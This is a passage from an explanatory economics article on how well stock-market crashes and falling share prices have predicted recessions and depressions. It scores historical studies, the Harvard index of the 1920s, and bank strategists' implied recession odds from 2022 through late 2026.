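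Some of the late crashes are probably errors in the data. Germany's price controls held down reported inflation from 1936 to 1948 and propped up reported share prices from 1943 to 1948. The measured loss of 91% in 1944–48 therefore includes losses that investors had suffered much earlier. Missing data for closed markets distort other wartime cases. But a forecaster at the time would have had the same distorted prices, so correcting the dates afterwards would not make the signal more usable.

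Even in the 27 cases where the crash and the economic peak fall in the same year, the crash gives little warning, because an observer recognises it only when the loss reaches 25%. Two crashes, India's of 1940–42 and Spain's of 1935–40, are also counted twice because each matches two depressions. The depressions matched to India's crash began in 1937 and 1943.

### Barro's one-in-five estimate

Barro (2009) used an earlier version of these data in *What Are the Odds of a Depression?* (*Wall Street Journal*, 4 March 2009) to estimate a roughly one-in-five chance that US GDP and consumption would fall by 10% or more. That version covered 34 countries and had 209 crashes outside major wars, of which 41 (20%) matched a depression. The chance of a major depression was 2%.

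The US avoided a depression. Output per person fell by roughly 4 to 5%, about half the decline the definition requires. Barro had also written that if the country avoided a depression, the downturn would still probably be the worst since the Second World War, and he was right.

No depression followed, so the 20% estimate has a Brier score of 0.20² = 0.04 (lower is better). A forecaster who ignored the crash and gave the yearly average of 3.8% would have scored 0.001. But one outcome is very weak evidence for choosing between the two forecasts, since both put the chance of a depression well below half. If one in five such crashes leads to a depression, always forecasting 20% would score 0.16 on average over many cases, and always forecasting 3.8% would score 0.19.

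A better test would cover every country whose shares crashed in 2008. Greece, which is in Barro and Ursúa's sample, did have a depression, with output per person falling by roughly a quarter over the following years. Counting only the United States makes the method look more prone to false alarms than it was.

The choice of comparison cases matters more than the score. In *Sizing Up The Odds Of A Depression*, a reply in *The New Republic*, Scheiber objected that Barro had pooled countries that did not resemble the United States. Almost none of the depressions had hit a developed country since the Second World War, which Scheiber attributed to governments rescuing banks and supporting demand. The list of matched cases supports the claim that such depressions were rare. Among the OECD members, only Portugal's depression of 1974–76, which came with a revolution, and Finland's of 1989–93 began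 after 1950.

Other details of the situation pointed to higher odds of a depression. In their October 2009 paper, Barro and Ursúa separately examined non-war crashes that occurred during a global slump and alongside a currency or banking crisis. Of these 37 crashes, 17 (46%) matched a depression, and Barro and Ursúa wrote that this figure applied to the United States at the start of 2009. A forecast of 46% would have had a Brier score of 0.21.

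The 46% is probably too high. Barro and Ursúa counted a case as a crisis case if a currency or banking crisis occurred at any time between the peak and the trough of the crash or the depression. A crash with a depression usually lasts longer than one without, which gives a crisis more years to occur. A crisis that began only in the third year of a depression would still count, though nobody could have known of it when shares fell. In early 2009 a reasonable forecaster could have defended a figure well below 20% or well above it, depending on which past crashes seemed most similar.

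### The noise-to-signal ratio

Researchers who study financial crises often judge warnings with the noise-to-signal ratio, which the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made popular in the 1990s. They worked with monthly data, mostly from developing countries, on currency crises (sudden large devaluations) and banking crises. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an indicator, such as the change in share prices over 12 months.
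2. Set a threshold as a percentile of each country's own history, for example the worst 10% of months. Markets differ in volatility, so a fall that is alarming in one country may be routine in another.
3. Count a signal as correct if a crisis follows within a fixed period, which was two years for currency crises.
4. Calculate the ratio below for many thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest value.

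noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate

The hit rate here is the share of pre-crisis months in which the signal was on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other months in which it was on. Suppose the signal was on in 12 of the 24 months before a crisis and in 30 of 200 other months. The hit rate is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 15%, and the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate is 0.30. A ratio of 1 means that the indicator is useless, because the signal is on just as often in quiet times as before crises.

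By this measure, share prices and an overvalued exchange rate were among the most reliable indicators of both currency and banking crises, followed closely by output and exports. Many other plausible indicators did badly. In an early ranking by this method, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signalled before 86% of crises, but its ratio of 1.00 was no better than that of random signals. Bank deposits did worse, with a ratio of 1.32.

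The share of signals that prove correct depends on how common crises are as well as on the noise-to-signal ratio. With a ratio of 0.30, a signal would be right 54% of the time if pre-crisis months made up 26% of the sample, roughly as they did in that ranking, but only 12% of the time if they made up 4%. A share-price signal that performed well in crisis-prone countries would therefore produce mostly false alarms in a country with few crises.

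Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio also favours signals that are rarely on. In the invented 14-quarter record used earlier, a 25% threshold has the best possible ratio, zero, but misses half of the recession quarters.

### Bank shares

Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021), in *Banking Crises Without Panics*, studied bank shares rather than a broad index, which includes companies that may have little to do with a financial crisis. Using returns from 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, they found that large falls in bank shares came before substantial contractions in credit and shortfalls in output, even when depositors and other creditors did not panic. Without a panic, a 30% fall in bank shares predicted that real GDP would be 2.7% lower after three years.

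The link may be partly causal, because losses reduce the capital banks need for lending. Bank shares may also simply fall along with everything else in a slump. However, an earlier draft, *Bank Equity and Banking Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2018), reported that the link remained after accounting for falls in other companies' shares. Another draft, *Identifying Banking Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2018), reported that bank shares tended to fall before other shares did and before the extra yield on risky debt rose. The crises then took one to three years to unfold in bank share prices, so an early signal would often have been small.

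Bank shares give many false alarms too. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) count 112 falls of more than 30% in bank shares and 47 episodes of widespread bank failures in the part of these data they use. Of the 47 episodes, 41 came with such a fall, a hit rate of 87%, but only 41 of the 112 falls came with widespread failures, a precision of 37%. In the other six episodes, bank shares still fell by at least 16%.

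These figures don't measure forecasting ability, because Baron and colleagues use bank shares to define crises. They count an episode as a crisis if bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or if there was a panic. They date its start to the first year in which bank shares had lost 30% or a panic occurred. So for many crises, a 30% fall in bank shares can't give advance warning, because it sets the start date.

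### Warnings from a boom

The signals so far all come from falling prices, but rising prices can also be a warning, because investors and lenders may be taking too much risk. Greenwood and colleagues tested this with data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They measured three-year changes in business debt as a percentage of GDP and in share prices after inflation. A country was in the "red zone" if its debt growth was in the top fifth of the sample, an increase of more than 9 percentage points of GDP, and its share price growth was in the top third.

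A new financial crisis began in 4% of all country-years. After a year in the red zone, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year and 45% within three. Their results also give the odds of a severe contraction, a year in which real GDP fell by 2% or more. The table compares booms with falls at different rates of debt growth.

| Business debt growth | Share prices over three years | Crisis within 1 year | Crisis within 3 years | Severe contraction within 1 year | Severe contraction within 3 years |
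|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | Top third | 13.3% | 45.3% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Top fifth | Bottom third | 6.4% | 19.3% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| Middle fifth | Top third | 2.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Middle fifth | Middle third | 4.5% | 8.0% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Middle fifth | Bottom third | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

When debt had grown quickly and share prices had risen, no severe contraction came in the following year, but the risk then grew steadily. When debt had grown quickly and share prices had fallen, more than a quarter of cases had a severe contraction within a year, and the proportion rose little over longer periods. Many of those countries were already in a financial crisis. After rapid debt growth, a forecaster looking one year ahead should therefore worry about falling share prices, while one looking three years ahead should also worry about rising prices.

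Share prices alone were a poor signal. With average debt growth, neither a boom nor a fall in prices raised the three-year odds by more than a few percentage points. The bottom third includes any fall of more than about 8% after inflation over three years, so most of these falls were much milder than Barro and Ursúa's crashes. The large difference that debt makes may still help to explain why some bear markets come with deep recessions and others do not, though the study did not examine bear markets directly.

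Greenwood and colleagues found that the red zone came before 20 of the 50 crises, a hit rate of 40%. Of the years without a new crisis, 11% had a red zone in the previous three years, a false-alarm rate that puts the noise-to-signal ratio at about 0.27. On average the signal first appeared 2.9 years before the crisis, a much longer lead than falling share prices have ever given.

The 45% comes from 75 country-years, 34 of which were followed by a crisis within three years, but these country-years are not independent. Denmark was in the red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, so one crisis accounts for three of the 34. The thresholds were also set using the whole sample. With thresholds based only on earlier data, being in the red zone raised the probability of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points instead of 38. Ending the data in 2000, before the global financial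 crisis, hardly changed the result. Two other lists of crises, which rely on historical accounts rather than bank shares, gave broadly similar results.

Before 2008, the boom warning in the United States came from housing. From 2002 to 2006, the country was in a second version of the red zone, based on household debt and house prices, in which the chance of a crisis within three years was 37%. At least one of the two versions came before 64% of the crises. A forecaster who watched only share prices and business debt would have missed many crises that could be seen coming in the housing data.

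### What share prices do after a crash

If the deepest crashes were simply accurate forecasts of disaster, share prices should not tend to rebound afterwards by more than the usual reward for holding risky shares. Goetzmann and Kim (2017) tested this in *Negative Bubbles* using monthly inflation-adjusted share prices from 101 markets between 1698 and 2015. They measured the change in prices over the 12 months after each 12-month fall.

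| Fall over 12 months | Cases | Higher a year later | Up at least 50% a year later | Down at least another 50% a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 26,681 | 47% | 6% | 2% |
| More than 10% | 16,190 | 47% | 7% | 2% |
| More than 30% | 4,170 | 51% | 13% | 5% |
| More than 50% | 1,032 | 59% | 26% | 9% |

Smaller falls tended to continue, which fits the evidence that investors recognise recessions slowly. After falls of more than 50%, prices rose more often than they fell, and a rise of at least 50% was almost three times as common as another halving. The windows overlap, so one long crash can account for many of the 1,032 cases.

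The rebound remained after the researchers controlled for depressions, financial crises and changes in GDP in the 14 markets with enough data. They think panic could explain it but did not test this. If they are right, part of a very deep fall reflects fear rather than news about the economy, so the fall makes the outlook seem worse than it is. This is compatible with Barro and Ursúa's finding that deeper crashes more often come with depressions, because investors can overreact to real trouble.

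The study measured later share prices, not output, so a rebound does not prove that a crash was a false alarm. US share prices rose by more than 40% between November 1929 and April 1930, but the economy kept shrinking until 1933.

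## How forecasters have read recession odds out of share prices

Economists at the Harvard Economic Service watched share prices rebound in early 1930. The Service sold business forecasts based partly on those prices, but its charts showed a direction without giving a probability. Bank strategists now convert a fall in share prices directly into a recession probability, as several did in 2022 and 2025, so anyone can compare their figures with what the economy did next.

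### The Harvard index of the 1920s

Warren Persons, a Harvard economist, introduced the index in 1919. He collected monthly economic series, removed the long-run trend and seasonal pattern from each, and divided the remainder by its usual variation, which put series in different units on one scale. For example, share prices 12% above their trend scored 1.5 if they typically strayed from it by 8%. He then combined series that tended to turn at the same time into three curves.

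| Curve | Main ingredients | Usual order of turning |
|---|---|---|
| A, speculation | Share prices and bank payments in New York | First |
| B, business | Bank payments outside New York and commodity prices | Some months later |
| C, money | Short-term interest rates | Last |

The theory was that low interest rates lift share prices, business then improves, and the demand for credit eventually pushes interest rates up. High rates then bring share prices down, and business follows. Forecasters therefore watched for the speculation curve to turn down while the money curve was high.

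The service became well known in 1920, when its curves pointed to the sharp slump that followed. The usual order reversed in 1929, when the economy peaked in August and share prices in September, so the speculation curve was still rising when business turned down. The October crash pushed the curve down, but in November the service told subscribers that a depression as severe as that of 1920–21 was outside the range of probability. It kept forecasting recovery through 1930 and closed not long afterwards.

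The index probably encouraged this optimism. Interest rates fell after the crash, and in the Harvard sequence falling rates come before a revival. The rebound in share prices by April 1930 would also have lifted the speculation curve again.

Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988), in *Forecasting the Depression*, asked whether the Harvard economists and Irving Fisher of Yale had misread their data or whether the data contained no warning. They ran statistical tests on the figures the forecasters had collected and on modern historical series. They found that Harvard and Fisher had both been systematically too optimistic, but that nothing in the data would have justified predicting a depression.

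On that evidence, reading the speculation curve more carefully would not have saved the service. Its clearer mistake was to treat a depression as practically impossible. In Barro and Ursúa's data, about one in five stock-market crashes outside wartime came with a depression. Nobody had that count in 1929, but it shows that a forecaster could have thought a depression unlikely and still given it a serious chance.

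### How a price fall becomes a probability

A team of strategists at the US bank JPMorgan, led by Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, publishes recession odds worked out from market prices. According to Daily Maverick's *JPMorgan Model Says Stocks in Free Fall Mean Recession Is a Lock* (2022), they compare the peak of each type of asset before past recessions with its trough during them. For shares, the simplest version of the calculation is:

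implied recession odds = fall so far ÷ average fall in past recessions

If shares fall 26% in an average recession and have fallen 13% so far, the implied odds of a recession are 50%. This assumes that investors don't know whether a recession is coming, so they set a price between the one that would suit a recession and the one that would suit continued growth.

This version assumes that without a recession, prices would not have fallen at all. But prices also fall in scares that come to nothing. If p is the probability of recession, R the usual fall in a recession and N the usual fall in a scare, then:

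fall so far = p × R + (1 − p) × N

p = (fall so far − N) ÷ (R − N)

In spring 2025 the S&P 500 fell 18.9%. If share prices fall 26% in a recession and don't fall otherwise, that implies a recession probability of 18.9 ÷ 26 = 73%. If they also fall 10% in scares that don't end in recession, the probability is (18.9 − 10) ÷ (26 − 10) = 56%. The result is even more sensitive to the size of the fall assumed for a recession.

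| Usual fall in a recession | Implied odds if scares cost nothing | Implied odds if scares cost 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 89% |
| 26% | 73% | 56% |
| 37% | 51% | 33% |

The 37% in the last row is the average fall in the post-war bear markets that came with a recession. Individual falls varied widely, with the S&P 500 losing 13.6% around the 1960 recession and 56.8% around the 2007–09 recession. A forecaster who reports a single percentage is therefore assuming, without saying so, how far shares would fall in a recession.

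Investors' dislike of risk pushes the implied odds up further. If they believe the chance of a recession is 30%, R is 26% and there are no scares, the price should fall by 7.8%. But a recession also threatens their jobs, so they may want extra compensation for holding shares, and the price may fall by 10.8% instead. The formula then gives odds of 42%, even though investors still believe they are 30%.

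### Implied odds against the post-war record

The formula can be checked against the post-war record. It gives the same odds of recession each time a fall in share prices reaches a given size, so the proportion of those falls that came with a recession should match those odds.

| When the fall reaches | Implied odds, no scares | Implied odds, 10% scares | Share that came with a recession since 1946 |
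|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 0% | 28% |
| 18% | 69% | 50% | 47% |
| 20% | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| 30% | Over 100% | Over 100% | 83% |

The simple formula overestimates the odds of recession for falls of every size. Allowing for 10% scares brings its estimates very close to the historical frequencies for falls of 18% and 20%, but it then gives a 0% chance of recession after a 10% fall and still gives more than 100% after a 30% fall. With only 13 falls of 20% or more, the close match could be luck. It is hard to see why a forecaster would prefer the formula to a table of past frequencies if one is available.

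Timing is a bigger problem. The 26% is how far prices had dropped by the trough, when everyone knew about the recession, whereas the fall so far is measured when few people do. The next table applies the simple formula to the S&P 500's close at the end of the month in which the economy peaked before each of the last five recessions, and to the index's lows in 2022 and 2025.

| Date | Fall from high | Implied odds | Recession |
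|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 1981 | 6.8% | 26% | Began the next month |
| End of July 1990 | 3.5% | 13% | Began the next month |
| End of March 2001 | 24.0% | 92% | Began the next month |
| End of December 2007 | 6.2% | 24% | Began the next month |
| End of February 2020 | 12.8% | 49% | Began the next month |
| October 2022 low | 25.4% | 98% | None |
| April 2025 low | 18.9% | 73% | None |

The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the worst day of each false alarm. Even so, the implied odds were below 50% just before four of the five recessions, and were 24% just before the long recession of 2007–09. They were 98% in October 2022, and no recession followed.

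### The odds of 2022

The S&P 500 entered a bear market on 13 June 2022, as inflation surged and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. That week JPMorgan's strategists put the implied odds of a US recession at 85%. BNN Bloomberg reported that they had used the average fall of 26% in the past 11 recessions. The index closed 22.1% below its record on 14 June, and dividing that fall by 26% gives the same 85%.

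The 85% was inferred from share prices and differed from JPMorgan's own forecast, though headlines presented it as a warning from the bank. A month earlier, Marko Kolanovic, JPMorgan's co-head of global research, had told Ossinger that "There will be no recession this year" (*JPMorgan research head bucks the bearish trend*, 2022). Kolanovic was right about the economy but too hopeful about shares, which ended the year about 19% lower.

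In the same month as the 85% estimate, Morgan Stanley strategists concluded that share prices did not yet reflect a full recession. They thought the S&P 500 could fall another 23% if one came, according to *The stock market hasn't priced in a recession just yet* (Daniel, 2022). The index was already 23% below its record, so a further 23% would have brought the total fall to about 41%. Dividing 23 by 41 gives implied odds of about 57%, compared with 90% using JPMorgan's 26%. Both banks were looking at the same prices, and most of the gap comes from how bad a recession they had in mind.

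Share prices recovered over the summer, and the implied odds of recession dropped to 51% in August. The odds rose to 92% by late September, after the Fed signalled that it would accept a weaker economy to bring inflation down. Daily Maverick reports that economists' consensus rose only from 40% to 50% over the same period. Base metal prices, which fall when factories buy less, implied odds of 96%. In credit markets, the extra interest investors charged to lend to companies had not risen much.

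At the October low, the simple formula gave a 98% chance of recession, but none followed. Output grew in the second half of 2022, and unemployment was about 3.5% at the end of the year. The JPMorgan strategists had warned in June that fear of a recession could become self-fulfilling if households and companies cut their spending, but spending held up.

The accuracy of the 85% forecast depends on the definition of a recession. According to the GDP figures published that summer, output had fallen for two quarters in a row. A contract that used those figures and defined a recession as two consecutive quarterly falls would have paid out, and the forecast would have had an excellent Brier score of 0.02. The NBER recorded no recession, so by its dates the score was 0.72. GDP was later revised to show a small rise in the second quarter of the two, so the two-quarter rule would no longer have indicated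 a recession either.

### The odds of spring 2025

The S&P 500 set a record on 19 February 2025 and then fell on worries about President Trump's economic policies. In March, JPMorgan's strategists calculated that the index implied a 33% chance of recession, while credit markets implied only 9% to 12%. According to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Strategists Say US Stocks Overplay Recession Risk*, the strategists judged from this gap that shares had fallen too far for the actual risk, so good news could lift them.

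In this use, the implied odds measure how much bad news investors have already priced in. When the odds were 33%, shares were about 9% below their high. An average recession would have taken them down about 17 more points, and avoiding one would have brought them back to that high. A strategist who thinks a recession is unlikely therefore sees high odds as a reason to buy rather than a warning.

The tariffs announced on 2 April sharply accelerated the index's fall, and it reached its low on 8 April. Around that date, the JPMorgan strategists' figures varied widely between markets, according to The Straits Times.

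| Market | Implied recession odds, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies | 79% |
| Base metals | 68% |
| S&P 500 | 62% |
| Five-year Treasury bonds | 54% |
| Debt of financially strong companies | 25% |

Panigirtzoglou gave most weight to the Russell 2000 because smaller companies depend more on the US economy. The index's 79% odds were for an average recession. For a mild one, the odds were almost 100%, according to Kaohoon International's *Fear of US Recession Skyrockets to 80%*. The difference again comes from the choice of R, since the same price implies a higher chance of recession when the expected fall is smaller.

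The 62% recession probability that the bank drew from the S&P 500 is lower than the 73% that an average fall of 26% in a recession would give for the 8 April low. It fits an average of about 30%, which is the average of the largest falls around the 12 post-war recessions, so the bank may have updated its figure after 2022.

JPMorgan's economists reached nearly the same number by a different method. *'There will be blood'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that they raised their recession odds to 60% on 4 April because they estimated that the tariffs would cost US households $700 billion. After Trump paused many of the tariffs, Goldman Sachs economists lowered their odds to 45%. In mid-April, Fidelity's *A US Recession In 2025?* (2025) reported that betting odds still put the chance of a recession that year above 50%.

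Share prices recovered quickly and set a new record on 27 June. The economy did shrink in the first quarter, but *Economist asks* reported on 2 May that Capital Economics played this down. The firm pointed to strong demand from private domestic buyers, though it thought this might reflect companies and households buying early to avoid the tariffs. It also cited a survey of manufacturers, which suggested that the tariffs were "weighing on the economy, but not crushing it". The firm called the fall in share prices a false signal before the outcome was known, and it was right, since output grew again in the second quarter and the NBER has announced no peak since.

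### Scoring the odds on the same outcome

The forecasts didn't all cover the same event. Implied odds have no deadline, economists usually mean the next 12 months or the current year, and betting contracts end on a fixed date. The table treats them all as forecasts that a recession, as dated by the NBER, would start within about a year. No such recession started, so each Brier score is the square of the stated probability, and lower is better.

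| When | Source | Odds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | S&P 500, implied | 92% | 0.85 |
| September 2022 | Economists' consensus | 50% | 0.25 |
| April 2025 | Russell 2000, implied | 79% | 0.62 |
| April 2025 | S&P 500, implied | 62% | 0.38 |
| April 2025 | JPMorgan economists | 60% | 0.36 |
| April 2025 | Betting odds | Above 50% | Above 0.25 |
| April 2025 | Goldman Sachs economists | 45% | 0.20 |
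| April 2025 | Company debt, implied | 25% | 0.06 |
| Either date | Post-war average | 16% | 0.03 |

The post-war average has the best score because it is the lowest probability in the table and no recession came. If one had started, the average would have scored 0.71 and the 92% forecast less than 0.01. Two episodes are too few to rank these forecasters, but they are evidence against the odds implied by the S&P 500. If its 92% and 62% had both been accurate, the chance of avoiding a recession both times would have been 0.08 × 0.38, or about 3%. With the economists' 50% and JPMorgan's 60%, it would have been 20%.

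Credit markets did best of the market indicators in 2025 and were also calm in 2022, so company debt is an attractive check on share prices. But a similar indicator, the gap between interest rates on short-term company debt and Treasury bills, looked just as good in the 1980s and then gave little warning of the 1990 recession.

### Where professional forecasters go wrong

Economists' odds were better than the stock market's in both episodes, but professional forecasters have a poor record on recessions and usually fail to predict the ones that occur. In a 2018 IMF working paper, Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of 153 recessions, the consensus of private forecasters had predicted only five by April of the year before. Forecasters did lower their estimates as a recession approached, but much too slowly, and they missed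 its size until the year was almost over. Official institutions' forecasts were no better.

The way economists publish forecasts accounts for part of this. A growth forecast is usually a single number, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 2.5%. The average is 1.15% growth, which looks like a forecast of no recession, although the economist thinks the risk is about twice normal. With these numbers, the forecast turns negative only when the chance of recession passes 56%. A rising risk shows up much sooner in stated probabilities, so they are the fairer comparison with share prices.

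Probabilities have their own weakness, because economists watch the stock market too. Investors and economists worried about the same interest rate rises in 2022 and the same tariffs in 2025, so their errors tend to point the same way and averaging their probabilities helps little. In September 2022, averaging the S&P 500's 92% with the economists' 50% would have given 71%, a worse forecast than the economists' alone. Combining share prices with growth forecasts is more likely to help in quiet times, when the growth forecasts are too hopeful and a falling market can prompt economists to reconsider them. Before the recessions of 1990 and 2007–09, though, the market had barely fallen either.

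### The position in late 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026. By 6 November it had fallen 5.65%, according to Morningstar's *S&P 500 Falls 2.68% This Week to 7376.86* (2026), and the simple formula gave implied odds of a recession of 22%. On 20 November the index closed at 6,954.60, 11.1% below the record, and the implied odds were 43%. By 1 December it had recovered to about 7,400, and the odds had dropped to 21%.

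The S&P 500 fell in November for the third month in a row, but it had set a record in October and was still up 8% for the year. ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026) links much of November's turbulence to AI shares, which fell after Democrats critical of data centres gained power in the midterm elections, and again when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. When Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later, the Nasdaq rose 6.5% in a day. News about one company's chief executive moved the implied recession odds by several points.

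The rest of the market was steadier. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The S&P 500 Is Having the Longest Losing Streak Since February 2020* that a fund holding companies in equal amounts did far better than the main index fund. This is mildly reassuring, because Chauvet and Potter found that an equally weighted index matched recessions better than large single companies did.

Interest rates are a second explanation for the fall. Duprey (2026), in *S&P 500 (SPX) Looks to Snap 3-Month Losing Streak*, reports a 4.9% yield on ten-year Treasury bonds and a 95% chance, based on prices on the prediction market Kalshi, that the Fed would raise rates on 9 December. Higher rates can lower share prices even when profits are safe. Nvidia's revenue, for example, had doubled in a year. But higher rates also slow borrowing and spending, so a fall caused by them doesn't rule out a later recession.

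Kalshi traders also bet on recessions directly. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents corresponds to odds of about 25%. On 8 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported that the odds of a recession that year had dropped to nearly zero. Three days earlier, the S&P 500 had lost 4.4% in a single session.

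The near-zero price mostly reflects the calendar. With less than two months of the year left, the chance of a recession starting before the end of December would have been under 3% at the post-war average rate, whatever share prices did. The rule for settling a contract can lower the number further. Recession contracts commonly depend on one of two tests:

- Under the two-quarter test, output has to fall in two consecutive quarters of the year. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so even a collapse in the fourth could not complete a pair.
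- Under a test that needs an NBER announcement by 31 December, a new recession would come too late. The committee has never announced a peak in less than four months, so in practice the economy would have had to peak by August.

Traders could be very worried about the economy and still price the 2026 contract at almost nothing. The 2027 contract is a better guide to their worries. On 21 November, the day after the low, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026) reported that it had risen to 25%. That is above the post-war average of 16% for a year and well below the 43% from the simple formula. It is close to 28%, the share of falls of 10% or more that have come with a recession, although those recessions began during the fall rather than in the following calendar year.

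The settlement rule also matters for 2027. Suppose a contract pays only if the NBER announces a recession by the end of that year, and the announcement comes seven months after the peak, about the average delay so far. Only a peak between January and May would count. If a recession is equally likely to start in any month, a price of 25 cents would imply a 60% chance that one starts in 2027. If the contract instead settles on the NBER's eventual dates, however late they are announced, the same price implies a 25% chance.
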